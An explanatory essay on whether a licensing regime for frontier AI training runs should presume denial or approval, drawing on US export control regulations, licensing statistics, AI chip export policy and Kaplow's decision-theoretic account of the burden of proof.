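# Presumption of denial or presumption of approval when an AI training run needs an individual license

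## What a licensing presumption decides

A licensing presumption is a rule for deciding an application when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a presumption of denial, the reviewer refuses the application unless the applicant shows enough to justify approval. Under a presumption of approval, the reviewer grants it unless there is enough reason to refuse. Case-by-case review falls between the two, with the reviewer weighing listed factors without a stated preference for either outcome. Export control agencies use all three policies, and a government that wanted to license the training of advanced AI models would also have to choose among them.

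For AI, the setting is a pause, a period in which a government forbids frontier training except for runs it has licensed or exempted. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model near or beyond the most capable existing ones. Because a model can't be tested before it exists, proposals usually define these runs by a size threshold, counted in the total arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run uses. A developer that wants to cross the threshold during the pause needs an individual license, which permits one named run after an agency has reviewed the application.

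Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer applies to train a model with four times that amount. It submits dangerous-capability test results for its previous model, all below the agency's limits, and a forecast that the larger model will also stay below them. The agency consults two outside experts. One thinks the forecast is sound, but the other notes that the developer's last forecast badly underestimated how well its model could write malicious code. The agency's reviewer asks more questions and gets reasonable answers, but still cannot say whether the run is acceptably safe.

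The reviewer refuses this developer under a presumption of denial, despite finding nothing dangerous in its plan, and lets the run go ahead under a presumption of approval, though nobody has shown it to be safe. Under case-by-case review, the reviewer has no rule for settling the application, and the outcome will depend on the exact wording of the test or the temperament of the people applying it. The presumption would have made no difference if the two experts had agreed and convinced the reviewer. It matters only for doubtful applications, but these could be common. Smith (2024) observes in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after training and deploying a model.

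Licenses for individual training runs have been proposed, but no country is known to require one. Smith outlined separate licenses for data centers, training and deployment, arguing that a license for deployment alone would miss earlier risks, such as the theft of a model from a poorly secured cluster. Bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would pause training above 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had safety rules in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, both bills went to committee and neither has become law. Current federal policy relies on voluntary oversight, which Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump in June 2026, expanded without requiring licenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.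 Evidence about how presumptions work therefore has to come from other fields, chiefly export control.

### Four parts of a burden

A legislature choosing between the two presumptions can set four rules separately, though people tend to group them into one question of who bears "the burden of proof."

The burden of production is the duty to put forward evidence on a point or lose on it. It applies before the agency weighs any evidence. If a training rule required results from a named set of tests and the developer left them out, the agency could reject the application without judging the run. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of sensitive goods and technology, wrote such a burden into its rules for AI chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips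 bound for China and Macau, among them Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change helps only exporters that certify that US customers will face no delays, that shipments to China and Macau will total no more than half the volume shipped to US customers, and that the buyer screens its own users. They must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips before export. An exporter that neither supplies the certification nor commits to supplying it before export stays under the presumption of denial.

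The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. Whoever bears it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, as one side or the other did in the imagined application. A presumption of denial puts this burden on the developer, and a presumption of approval puts it on the agency. A law that allows training by default but lets an official stop it also puts the burden on the agency. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one example, the Frontier Act, a House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk."

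The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. "More likely than not" is a low standard, and "beyond a reasonable doubt" is a very high one. The higher the standard, the more the burden of persuasion matters. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that the run is acceptably safe, and let *s* be the standard, which is at least one half. The party with the burden wins only if the probability of its claim exceeds *s*. If the developer must prove safety, the agency approves when *p* > *s*. If the agency must prove danger, it refuses when 1 − *p* > *s*, so it approves when *p* is at least 1 − *s*. The two rules give different answers for every application with *p* between 1 − *s* and *s*, a band of width 2*s* − 1.

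At a standard of 0.5, the band is a single point, the exact tie. At 0.75 it covers half the scale, and at 0.95 it covers nine-tenths. A legislature that adopts "more likely than not" can therefore assign the burden to either side without changing many outcomes. If it demands near-certainty, the assignment decides almost every application. Reviewers do not compute *p*, however, and applications will not be spread evenly along the scale. A single probability also leaves out how severe the harm would be if the run went wrong.

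The remaining rule covers what happens when the reviewer does not decide. Some licensing laws provide for deemed approval, which grants permission automatically if the reviewer misses a deadline. Deemed approval can reverse a presumption of denial, because an agency with too few staff would let through runs that nobody had examined. If the law instead presumes approval but sets no enforceable deadline, an agency can block a run indefinitely by doing nothing, and never has to give a reason.

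Because the four rules vary independently, a policy's name is a poor guide to how hard the policy is to satisfy. One country might presume denial but let a developer overcome that presumption by showing that its run is more likely than not to stay below a capability limit. Another might review each case with no presumption, but under a statute that allows a license only if the reviewer is 95 percent confident that the run will stay below the same limit. A developer whose evidence leaves reviewers 70 percent confident would get a license in the first country and be refused one in the second.

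Evidence requirements can make a license easier or harder to get even when the standard is the same. An applicant may find it easier to overcome a presumption of denial with a sound security plan and one set of test results than to qualify for a neutral review that requires outside audits, supply data and certificates from business partners. The 2026 chip rule is relatively demanding. An exporter must meet nine numbered requirements just to qualify for a neutral review, and BIS can still refuse the license after that review.

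### The policies in US export regulations

*Part 742* of the Export Administration Regulations, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, contains the licensing policies for most items on the government's control list. Sections 742.1 to 742.9 use "policy of denial," "presumption of denial," "case-by-case" and "presumption of approval" many times but define none of them. No clause in those sections that contains the word "presumption" specifies how much evidence is needed to overcome it. Applicants have to work out the meaning from the surrounding text.

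Under a policy of denial, the strictest kind, BIS refuses applications, with at most narrow listed exceptions. Section 742.6(b)(1)(i)(F) applies this policy to certain firearms and spacecraft items destined for China, and lists no factors for BIS to weigh. The next clause applies the same policy to firearms bound for any country when there is "reason to believe" that the transaction involves criminal organizations, rebel groups or street gangs, so a fairly modest suspicion is enough for a near-certain refusal.

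Policies of denial usually list their exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Application Review Policy* (2022), guidance on trade with Russia and Belarus, put most applications under a policy of denial but kept case-by-case review for flight safety, maritime safety, civil nuclear safety, humanitarian needs and a few other purposes. Even when an application fit an exception, reviewers still assessed whether the transaction would benefit the Russian or Belarusian government or defense sector.

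A presumption of denial leaves the applicant more room. Section 742.4(b)(7) applies one to exports that would make a "material contribution" to the weapons systems of Burma, Cambodia, China or Venezuela. The same paragraph sets a general policy of approval for exports to civil users for civil uses. Both policies share a list of seven factors:

- whether the export suits its stated use;
- how significant the item is for the importing country's weapons;
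- whether any party is a military end user;
- how reliable the parties are, including past denials, past diversion, secure storage and whether US officials can check on the item later;
- whether any party takes part in military activities;
- whether the importing government has policies that redirect civil imports to military use;
- how effective the importing country's own export controls are.

Reviewers must also assess the effect on the US defense industrial base. Which of the two policies applies depends on a finding of fact. BIS normally approves a license for a machine tool if it concludes that the tool is going to a civil factory, and normally refuses if it concludes that the tool would help to build missiles. The paragraph does not assign the burden of proof on that question. A training rule that presumed denial only for "dangerous" runs would have the same gap, since most of the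 argument would be over whether the run was dangerous.

Section 742.2(b) is a typical clause for case-by-case review. It covers precursor chemicals, pathogens and related equipment, and BIS must deny a license if the export would make a material contribution to chemical or biological weapons. Ten factors guide that judgment, including the end use, the risk of diversion, the importing country's record and export controls, the reliability of the parties, any assurances against weapons use, and whether a contract already exists. The factors are unranked, and BIS may consider others. The review favors neither approval nor denial, but its outcome depends on whether the contribution would be material. The clause leaves open whether BIS should approve or deny the license when the answer remains unclear, as it does for the reviewer with two disagreeing experts.

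The presumption of approval in section 742.6(b)(2)(ii) covers only one class of equipment, with its software and technology, for export to nine countries, among them Finland, Israel, Mexico and Singapore, and only when the recipient is a government or someone the government has designated under a contract. An exporter selling to a designated recipient must attach a statement from the government that it made the designation, so the applicant still bears a burden of production. Section 742.4(b)(1) has much the same effect as a presumption of approval without using the term. For most national security items going to countries outside a list of concern, it directs BIS to approve applications "unless there is a significant risk" of diversion to a listed country. That wording is more useful to an applicant than the phrase "presumption of approval" because it specifies what would defeat the application.

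The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also combines these policies. Part 742 lists aircraft and their parts among the items that BIS will generally refuse for Syria, but parts for the safety of civil aviation get review "on a case-by-case basis, with a presumption of approval." For one group of items that includes some quantum and advanced chip technology, favored partners get a presumption of approval, countries of concern get a presumption of denial, and other destinations get case-by-case review. BIS explains in guidance on a 2020 rule that one set of blacklisted companies gets case-by-case review for certain items that support telecom systems only below the 5G level, and a presumption of denial for other items. If an application for a national security item meets the criteria of several policies, the most restrictive one applies.

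### From application to appeal

An application goes through the procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 750*, whatever the licensing policy. BIS registers the application, which starts a ninety-day clock. Within nine days it must ask for missing information, return the application, approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, or refer it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review any application, though they can waive review of whole types. Energy looks mainly at nuclear proliferation and Defense at national security and regional stability, while State has the widest list of concerns.

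A reviewing department has thirty days to recommend approval or denial. Recommending denial takes more work because the department must give reasons and cite a basis in both statute and regulation. If it misses the deadline or leaves out the reasons, the regulations treat it as having no objection to whatever BIS decides. Within the government, the burden of production therefore falls on the department that wants to refuse the license, even for items under a presumption of denial.

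When departments disagree, the chair of the Operating Committee decides after hearing from them and considering anything the applicant presents in person. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The Advisory Committee and the Review Board both decide by majority vote.

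| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it | 9 | 9 |
| Departments send recommendations | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee chair decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

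The stages add up to the ninety days that Part 750 allows for resolving an application or sending it to the President. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign an appeal to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of a department can appeal further. A decision stands if nobody appeals it within five days.

In practice, a decision can take much longer than ninety days. The count excludes time when BIS is waiting for answers from the applicant, checking on the foreign recipient, seeking assurances from another government or notifying Congress. Section 750.4 also sets no consequence if BIS misses the deadline, so a late application is not deemed approved. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that the agency had a backlog in February 2025, after applications went on hold earlier that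 month. During such a hold, an exporter that needs a license cannot ship, just as if it had been refused, even if the policy for its goods is a presumption of approval.

If BIS decides to refuse a license, it must send the applicant a notice of intent to deny within five days. The notice must give the legal basis and, as far as national security permits, the specific considerations behind the decision. It must also state what changes or restrictions, if any, would allow BIS to reconsider, which leaves room to negotiate. In the imagined training case, the regulator could have used a similar notice to offer the developer a smaller run, or to offer to reconsider if an independent team repeated the forecast.

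The applicant has twenty days to reply. The denial becomes final without further word unless BIS announces a change of mind by the forty-fifth day after the notice. Silence from BIS after the reply therefore counts against the applicant, whereas silence from a department during the review helps the applicant, because the department gives up its objection.

An applicant who is denied a license can appeal within forty-five days under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 756*. The appeal must include a full written statement of why the decision was wrong, and it goes to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the agency that issued the denial. The Under Secretary may grant or refuse an informal hearing, where courtroom rules of evidence do not apply, and must decide within "a reasonable time" and give written reasons. The denial stays in force during the appeal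 unless the Under Secretary grants a stay, and the decision on appeal is final within the agency. The applicant can argue that BIS misjudged the evidence, but Part 756 excludes challenges to the regulations, so anyone who objects to the presumption itself has to ask BIS to change the rule.

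## What export control agencies did under each policy

If a presumption controls decisions, an agency should deny most applications under a presumption of denial and approve most under a presumption of approval. BIS decides tens of thousands of applications a year, enough in principle to test this. But its published totals combine applications reviewed under all of its policies, and the more detailed figures are incomplete. Several of those figures became public only because members of Congress asked for them.

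### Approval rates for all applications

The latest full breakdown of applications by outcome is in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. BIS processed 37,943 applications that year. It approved 32,365 (85 percent), returned 4,998 without action (13 percent) and denied 580 (2 percent). BIS returns an application when the application has a deficiency that is crucial to processing and that BIS cannot correct, such as missing information. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* has a total of about 30,500 applications for calendar year 2025 but no breakdown.

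BIS has a denial rate of only 2 percent, even though its regulations contain many presumptions of denial. Much of the reason is what exporters apply to ship, and where. About a third of the applications in fiscal 2023 were for military items that the government had moved from the State Department's control list to BIS's. BIS approved 92 percent of these and denied only 42 out of 12,328. Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom were the top destinations for such goods by value. If American companies applied to sell more aircraft parts to Japan next year, the overall approval rate would probably rise even if BIS treated every other application as before.

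The US government approves a smaller share of applications for China, 69.9 percent in fiscal 2022, according to Reuters' *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China*. That rate is also an average over several policies.

The approval rate also depends on whether the total includes returned applications. In fiscal 2023 it was 85 percent with them and 98 percent without them. Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warned that leaving them out can skew the rate, and that results also change with the length of the period. Neither method is clearly right, because an exporter whose application is returned without a decision still has no license, but BIS has not judged the export and the exporter may be able to reapply with better paperwork.

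A more serious problem is that exporters choose whether to apply. BIS publishes its licensing policies, so a company can guess its chances before it spends money on an application. Export control lawyers and BIS have said that most companies do not apply if they expect a denial, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024).

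Suppose 100 companies want to export something under a presumption of denial, and ten of them have a strong enough case to overcome it. If all 100 apply, BIS approves 10 percent. If only those ten and two others apply, BIS approves 83 percent. The policy, the reviewers, and the number of licenses are the same in both situations. The approval rate can therefore be high even when the presumption prevents almost all companies from exporting. The number of applications that companies never filed would be more informative, but nobody has that count.

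Disagreements between departments roughly indicate how many applications were doubtful, and so how often a presumption could have mattered. In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 disputed applications, or 1.6 percent of the total, and 45 of them went on to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. Most of the applications BIS receives therefore seem fairly easy to decide. But these figures understate the number of doubtful applications, because reviewers can all be uncertain without disagreeing, and can settle a hard case by returning it or attaching conditions to an approval.

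Approval rates also count licenses with strict conditions the same as licenses with hardly any. A license might, for example, allow a shipment only if the buyer uses the goods at one site or lets American officials inspect them. Officials from the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them (*Export Controls*, 2025). BIS replied that the conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

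A federal audit provides some direct evidence that licensing officers follow the written rules. The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce Department OIG, 2024) examined the review of exports to China over fiscal years 2018 to 2022, when BIS decided 24,048 applications. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the auditors looked at 76 of the 17,801 approvals and found none contrary to the regulations. Even if the sample was random, the error rate could still be nearly 4 percent, or about 700 licenses. The sample also included only approvals, so it could not reveal applications that BIS wrongly refused. And where the regulations have officers weigh a list of factors, very few decisions would count as contrary to them.

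Waiting times have grown much more than a reader of the written policies would expect. The average application took 38 days in fiscal 2023, 60 in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025. In a July letter to BIS, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) connected the delays to the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff and cited reports that BIS was holding routine applications indefinitely. If the staff losses came in 2025, they cannot explain the whole increase, since nearly all of it had happened by 2024.

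Exporters also waited for licenses to ship to friendly countries. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites data from chip companies showing that their licenses for allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. BIS would probably have approved most of these exports eventually.

### Suppliers of Huawei and SMIC

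The Entity List is BIS's blacklist of foreign companies, institutions and people. Exporters need an individual license to send a listed party goods that BIS controls, and BIS presumes denial for most listed Chinese parties. Approvals for these parties therefore seem to be the best available test of whether BIS follows a presumption of denial in practice.

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data on the listed companies Huawei, which makes telecom equipment, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chipmaker. The data covered November 9, 2020 to April 20, 2021, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). In that period BIS approved 113 licenses worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's.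 Free Malaysia Today's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods* (2021) reported approval rates of 69 percent for Huawei's suppliers and above 90 percent for SMIC's.

Neither company was under a blanket presumption of denial, which would have made these rates remarkable. BIS explained in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) that Huawei and SMIC, unlike most listed parties, had "more complex licensing policies" that included case-by-case review. Huawei's suppliers faced the 5G split described earlier, and the totals that Congress released combine applications under case-by-case review with those under the presumption of denial. Huawei's 69 percent could mean that BIS approved nearly all of the first group and refused nearly all of the second, or equally that reviewers ignored the distinction and approved about two-thirds of each.

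In August 2020 BIS extended its control over Huawei to foreign-made products that depended on certain American technology, software or equipment. Suppliers then needed licenses for goods that BIS had never regulated before, and BIS approved items such as office furniture, exercise equipment and touchscreen sensors. Reviewers had little reason to refuse such goods, many of which Huawei could buy elsewhere. The extension also inflated the dollar totals. BIS added that exporters estimate the value of a license over about four years, and that many licenses are never fully used. The $103 billion in licenses for the two companies was therefore an upper estimate of possible trade, not a measure of goods shipped.

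BIS objected at the time that the data were "an arbitrary snapshot in time," according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021). Later releases partly support the complaint. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023), its chairman, Michael McCaul, said that BIS had denied only 8 percent of licenses for listed Chinese companies in the first three months of 2022. BIS counted 3,934 applications from 2018 to 2023, of which it approved 2,641 and denied, revoked or returned the other 33 percent. The two percentages can both be correct, because McCaul's covers one quarter and counts only denials, while BIS's covers six years and also counts revoked and returned applications.

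BIS looks stricter still by a third measure, the dollar value of the applications. The approved applications in the six-year data were worth about $335 billion and the unsuccessful ones about $545 billion, so BIS approved 67 percent of the applications but only 38 percent of the value. Large requests evidently did worse than small ones, which is roughly what one would hope for from a reviewer concerned with military importance. However, price is a poor measure of danger, and a few very large applications could account for the difference.

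| Applications | Period | Share approved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fiscal 2023 | 85% | BIS |
| Military items moved from the State Department's list | Fiscal 2023 | 92% | BIS |
| All exports to China | Fiscal 2022 | 70% | Reuters |
| Exports involving listed Chinese parties | 2018–2023 | 67% | BIS |
| Suppliers of Huawei | Nov. 2020–Apr. 2021 | 69% | Free Malaysia Today |
| Suppliers of SMIC | Nov. 2020–Apr. 2021 | Over 90% | Free Malaysia Today |

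A reader cannot tell from the approval rates alone which policy applied to which row. License applications to supply a blacklisted chipmaker were approved at about the same rate as applications to export military goods, which were bound largely for allies. Applications involving listed Chinese parties were approved almost as often as those for China as a whole, even though BIS presumes denial for most of these parties.

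Licensing for companies on the Entity List suggests that the people running the agency can matter more than its written policy. BIS reported in its fiscal 2025 review that the Biden administration had granted more than 2,100 licenses for these companies, most of them for Huawei and SMIC. It reported that the Trump administration granted 16 from April to December 2025, and only for unusual situations such as closing down operations in sanctioned countries. The rate fell from about 130 licenses a quarter to about five. BIS credited the end of what it called "rubber-stamping" and did not mention any change to the companies' licensing policies.

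The comparison comes from an administration praising itself over its predecessor, and it omits the number of applications in either period. Exporters may have stopped applying once they saw that the new leadership would refuse, and the general slowdown at BIS must have held up some licenses. But these probably don't explain the whole drop, and the agency had probably also become much less willing to approve. Case-by-case review lets officials go from approving most applications to approving almost none without rewriting a regulation.

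### AI chips

The history of AI chip export controls is easier to follow because the government changed the policy for one known product, and outsiders could then see roughly how many units left the country.

In January 2025, shortly before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). It set different presumptions depending on where the chips were going and how much computing power the buyer wanted, so two orders for the same chip could start with opposite presumptions. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The agency later wrote that the rule "would have suffocated the global AI industry." A training rule could use a similar design, with a presumption that becomes less favorable as runs get larger, but the AI Diffusion Rule provides no evidence of whether this works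 because BIS chose not to enforce it.

Policy toward China then changed several times. In 2025 BIS restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that companies could previously export without a license, and the government later cleared it for the Chinese market. In December 2025 the government also agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, after earlier blocking those sales, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. BIS did not replace the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review until January 2026, and that review is subject to the certifications and laboratory tests described earlier.

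The administration had already decided to allow some H200 exports before the licensing policy changed, and the new policy made it possible to carry out that decision. A reader who took "case-by-case" to mean that BIS had no preference would have misjudged an application's chances. Staff may also have had less freedom than the label suggests. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

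Engadget, citing Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that approved companies could buy up to 75,000 H200 chips. Nvidia had not yet delivered any. The buyers had reportedly pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which was promoting domestic chips and worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Its suspicion came partly from the terms of sale, under which the US government takes 25 percent of the revenue and the chips must, for legal reasons, pass through US territory first.

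On July 14, 2026, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the Chinese government allowed limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licenses issued case by case. Each company's American allowance was thought to be as high as 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. By late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

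The move to case-by-case review changed approvals a great deal but shipments very little. Companies that had faced a presumption of denial now had permission to buy tens of thousands of chips. Approvals are the better measure of what BIS did, because shipments also depended on a second government with its own reasons to refuse. Even the approvals don't show the effect of the presumption alone, because the January rule introduced its other requirements at the same time and the President had already agreed to the sales.

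Congress may take some of this choice away from BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act would put into law restrictions on exporting the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern and give Congress more oversight of licensing, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Senator Jim Banks got it into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The White House later added provisions on Chinese companies that use American chips in data centers abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's sources said congressional leaders had agreed to keep the act in the final defense bill, which still had to pass.

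BIS made the January change by issuing a rule, without a vote in Congress. If the act becomes law, BIS could not relax the act's restrictions the same way, although how much this matters for the H200 depends on which chips the final text covers. The American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD lobbied against the provisions, arguing that overly broad restrictions would push China to develop its own chips faster. That objection would apply equally to a strict BIS rule. Putting a presumption into statute would make it harder for a company or a president to undo, but also harder to correct if the technology or the evidence changed.

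### The "strong presumption" for missiles

A presumption of denial is less useful if the buyer can get the same item from another country. The United States and its European allies began to coordinate their export controls in 1949 for this reason, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The Missile Technology Control Regime is a later, similar arrangement, an informal agreement among governments whose industries can supply missiles or their parts. BIS's regulations control the items on the regime's list.

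The regime's guidelines set a "strong presumption" of denial for the most sensitive items, called Category I, which include complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. A government may approve a transfer on rare occasions if the recipient's government gives binding assurances about the item's use and the supplier's government takes responsibility for making sure those assurances hold. The guidelines allow no exception for factories that produce Category I items. Each member makes its own licensing decisions, so the presumption depends on every government applying it about as strictly as the others.

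The guidelines do not set a standard of proof for the word "strong" or say how rare approvals must be. In practice, they restrain governments through the assurances they require and the responsibility that the approving government accepts. An agreement on AI training could likewise make any government that licensed a run answerable to the others for the developer's security and conduct. Officials would then have a reason to be careful even if the developer had made a persuasive case.

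A large surveillance drone can meet the payload and range limits even if its designers never meant it to work as a missile, and the strong presumption of denial then applies to it too. A government that wants to sell such drones can try to avoid the presumption by arguing that they belong in a category with a more lenient policy. Similarly, a developer just above a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might argue that some of its computation should not count toward the total, or that it was doing two smaller runs. If the regulator agreed, the presumption would not apply.

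### Applying the record to training runs

An export license usually concerns a product that already exists. Before BIS approves an H200 shipment, it knows the chip's specifications, and a laboratory can test the chips. BIS is mostly uncertain about who will use the chips, for what, and whether they will pass them on. A training license concerns a model that nobody has made yet, so the reviewer may know the developer very well and still be unsure what the model will be able to do.

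Many of the factors in export rules, such as a buyer's past diversions or its country's export controls, would help a training regulator judge the security of a data center or the honesty of an applicant, but none of them would help much in forecasting dangerous capabilities. BIS can also do much of its checking after goods ship. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,786 checks after shipment and only 54 before granting a license. A training regulator that waited until the end of a run would be inspecting a finished model, which someone might already have stolen or misused.

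A training regulator will also receive far fewer applications than BIS, which can deny 580 in a year without much effect on its approval rate. If the regulator received ten applications in a year, refusing two would lower its approval rate from 100 to 80 percent, and an observer could not tell whether the presumption or the quality of those two applications was responsible. With so few cases, observers would learn far more from the agency's written reasons than from its totals.

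Other findings apply more easily to training licenses because they concern applicants and agencies rather than chips. Exporters who expect a refusal do not apply, and developers probably would not either, so a low number of denials would not show that a presumption of denial was lenient. Officials could also turn case-by-case review into near-automatic approval or refusal after a change of government, as BIS's treatment of listed companies suggests. BIS considers whether a buyer could get comparable goods elsewhere, and developers are likely to make a similar argument to a training regulator, that a foreign competitor will build the same model anyway. That argument is weaker if the other countries with leading developers have joined the pause.

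Approving a license would probably have more immediate consequences for training than it has had for exports. BIS says exporters leave many licenses partly unused, and in the H200 case the Chinese government held back chips that the United States had agreed to sell. A developer with a license, a finished data center and a waiting research team would have strong reasons to start training and would not need a foreign government's agreement.

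## Choosing the presumption: the costs of wrongly approving and wrongly refusing

A regulator that licenses training runs can mistakenly approve a run that causes grave harm or refuse one that would have been safe and useful. The export record shows how officials behaved under each presumption, but not which mistake a training regulator should work harder to avoid. That depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it would do.

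### The approval threshold

Let *q* be the probability that a run causes grave harm, *H* the loss if it does, and *B* the benefit if it does not. Both amounts measure the difference from what would happen if the regulator refused, so refusal counts as zero. Approval brings an expected benefit of (1 − *q*)*B* and an expected loss of *qH*. The benefit is larger, and the regulator should approve, when

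*q* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Suppose a successful run would bring society $5 billion in benefits and a disaster would cost it $1 trillion. These figures, like those in the worked examples below, are invented to illustrate the rule. The regulator should refuse any run whose chance of disaster is above 5/1,005, or about 0.5 percent. It should therefore refuse a run even if it is 99 percent sure that the run is safe, because the expected loss is $10 billion and the expected benefit is just under $5 billion. A reviewer who approved any run that was more likely safe than not could approve one with a 49 percent chance of losing $1 trillion.

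If 2 percent of the runs in developers' applications would cause grave harm, a regulator with no other evidence should refuse them all. A review that separates dangerous runs from safe ones could change that, even if it makes errors. Out of 10,000 applications, 200 would be dangerous and 9,800 safe. A review that passed 95 percent of the safe runs would pass 9,310 of them. If it also passed 46 of the dangerous runs (23 percent), a run that passed would have a 0.49 percent chance of causing grave harm, just low enough to approve. If it passed 60 (30 percent), the chance would be 0.64 percent, and the regulator should refuse even the runs that passed.

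Each later row of the table changes one input from the first row. The last column gives the largest share of dangerous runs the review can pass while approval remains worthwhile.

| Risk before review | Benefit *B* | Loss *H* | Approve below | Dangerous runs the review may pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% | 23% |
| 2% | $5 billion | $10 trillion | 0.05% | 2.3% |
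| 2% | $1 billion | $1 trillion | 0.1% | 4.7% |
| 10% | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% | 4.3% |
| 2% | $25 billion | $1 trillion | 2.4% | No limit |
| 2% | $5 billion | $200 billion | 2.4% | No limit |
| 0.4% | $5 billion | $1 trillion | 0.5% | No limit |

In the last three rows the risk is below the threshold before the review begins, so the regulator should approve unless the review finds a problem. In the first row, the answer reverses if the benefit rises above about $20 billion, the loss falls below about $245 billion, or the starting risk falls below 0.5 percent. People who study AI risk disagree by far more than these changes, so two officials could accept the formula, use numbers each can defend, and choose opposite presumptions.

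### Kaplow's theory of proof

The threshold is a simple case of a theory that Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, set out in *Burden of Proof* (2012). Most legal rules punish past acts, and the strength of evidence a court demands under them matters mainly because it changes how people behave beforehand. Demanding weaker evidence deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones. Licensing is different because the authority decides whether a future act will happen. Kaplow compares it to medicine. A sensible doctor wouldn't operate merely because a diagnosis was more than 50 percent likely, without considering how much surgery would help a sick patient or harm a healthy one.

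For licensing, Kaplow places the best cutoff where the gain from refusing slightly more applications equals the loss. The gain is the number of harmful acts people apply to commit, multiplied by how often such acts produce borderline evidence and by the net harm each would do. The loss is the number of harmless acts people apply to carry out, multiplied by how often those produce the same borderline evidence and by the benefit each would bring.

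In the example, wrongly approving all 200 dangerous runs would cost $200 trillion, at $1 trillion each, and wrongly refusing all 9,800 safe runs would cost $49 trillion, at $5 billion each. The regulator should therefore approve a run only if the evidence is at least about four times as likely to come from a safe run as from a dangerous one. The "more likely than not" standard ignores these costs. Because there are 49 safe runs for every dangerous one, a regulator using it would approve on evidence up to 49 times as likely to come from a dangerous run as from a safe one.

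Kaplow's cutoff depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, so high stakes do not always call for caution. Multiplying both by ten leaves the cutoff where it was. He gives the example of a driving test, where an examiner should be more confident before passing someone who will carry hazardous materials than before passing an ordinary driver. He also insists on counting base rates (how common harmful acts are among all applications), although courts are often reluctant to use them. For training runs, the base rate is the hardest number to find because there is no record of past disasters to count.

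### When evidence is missing or weak

In Kaplow's analysis of licensing, whether the default is permission or prohibition matters only for breaking ties, because his hypothetical authority can judge the strength of the evidence in every case and compare it with the right cutoff. Similarly, a regulator that could estimate *q* accurately for every run would not need a presumption.

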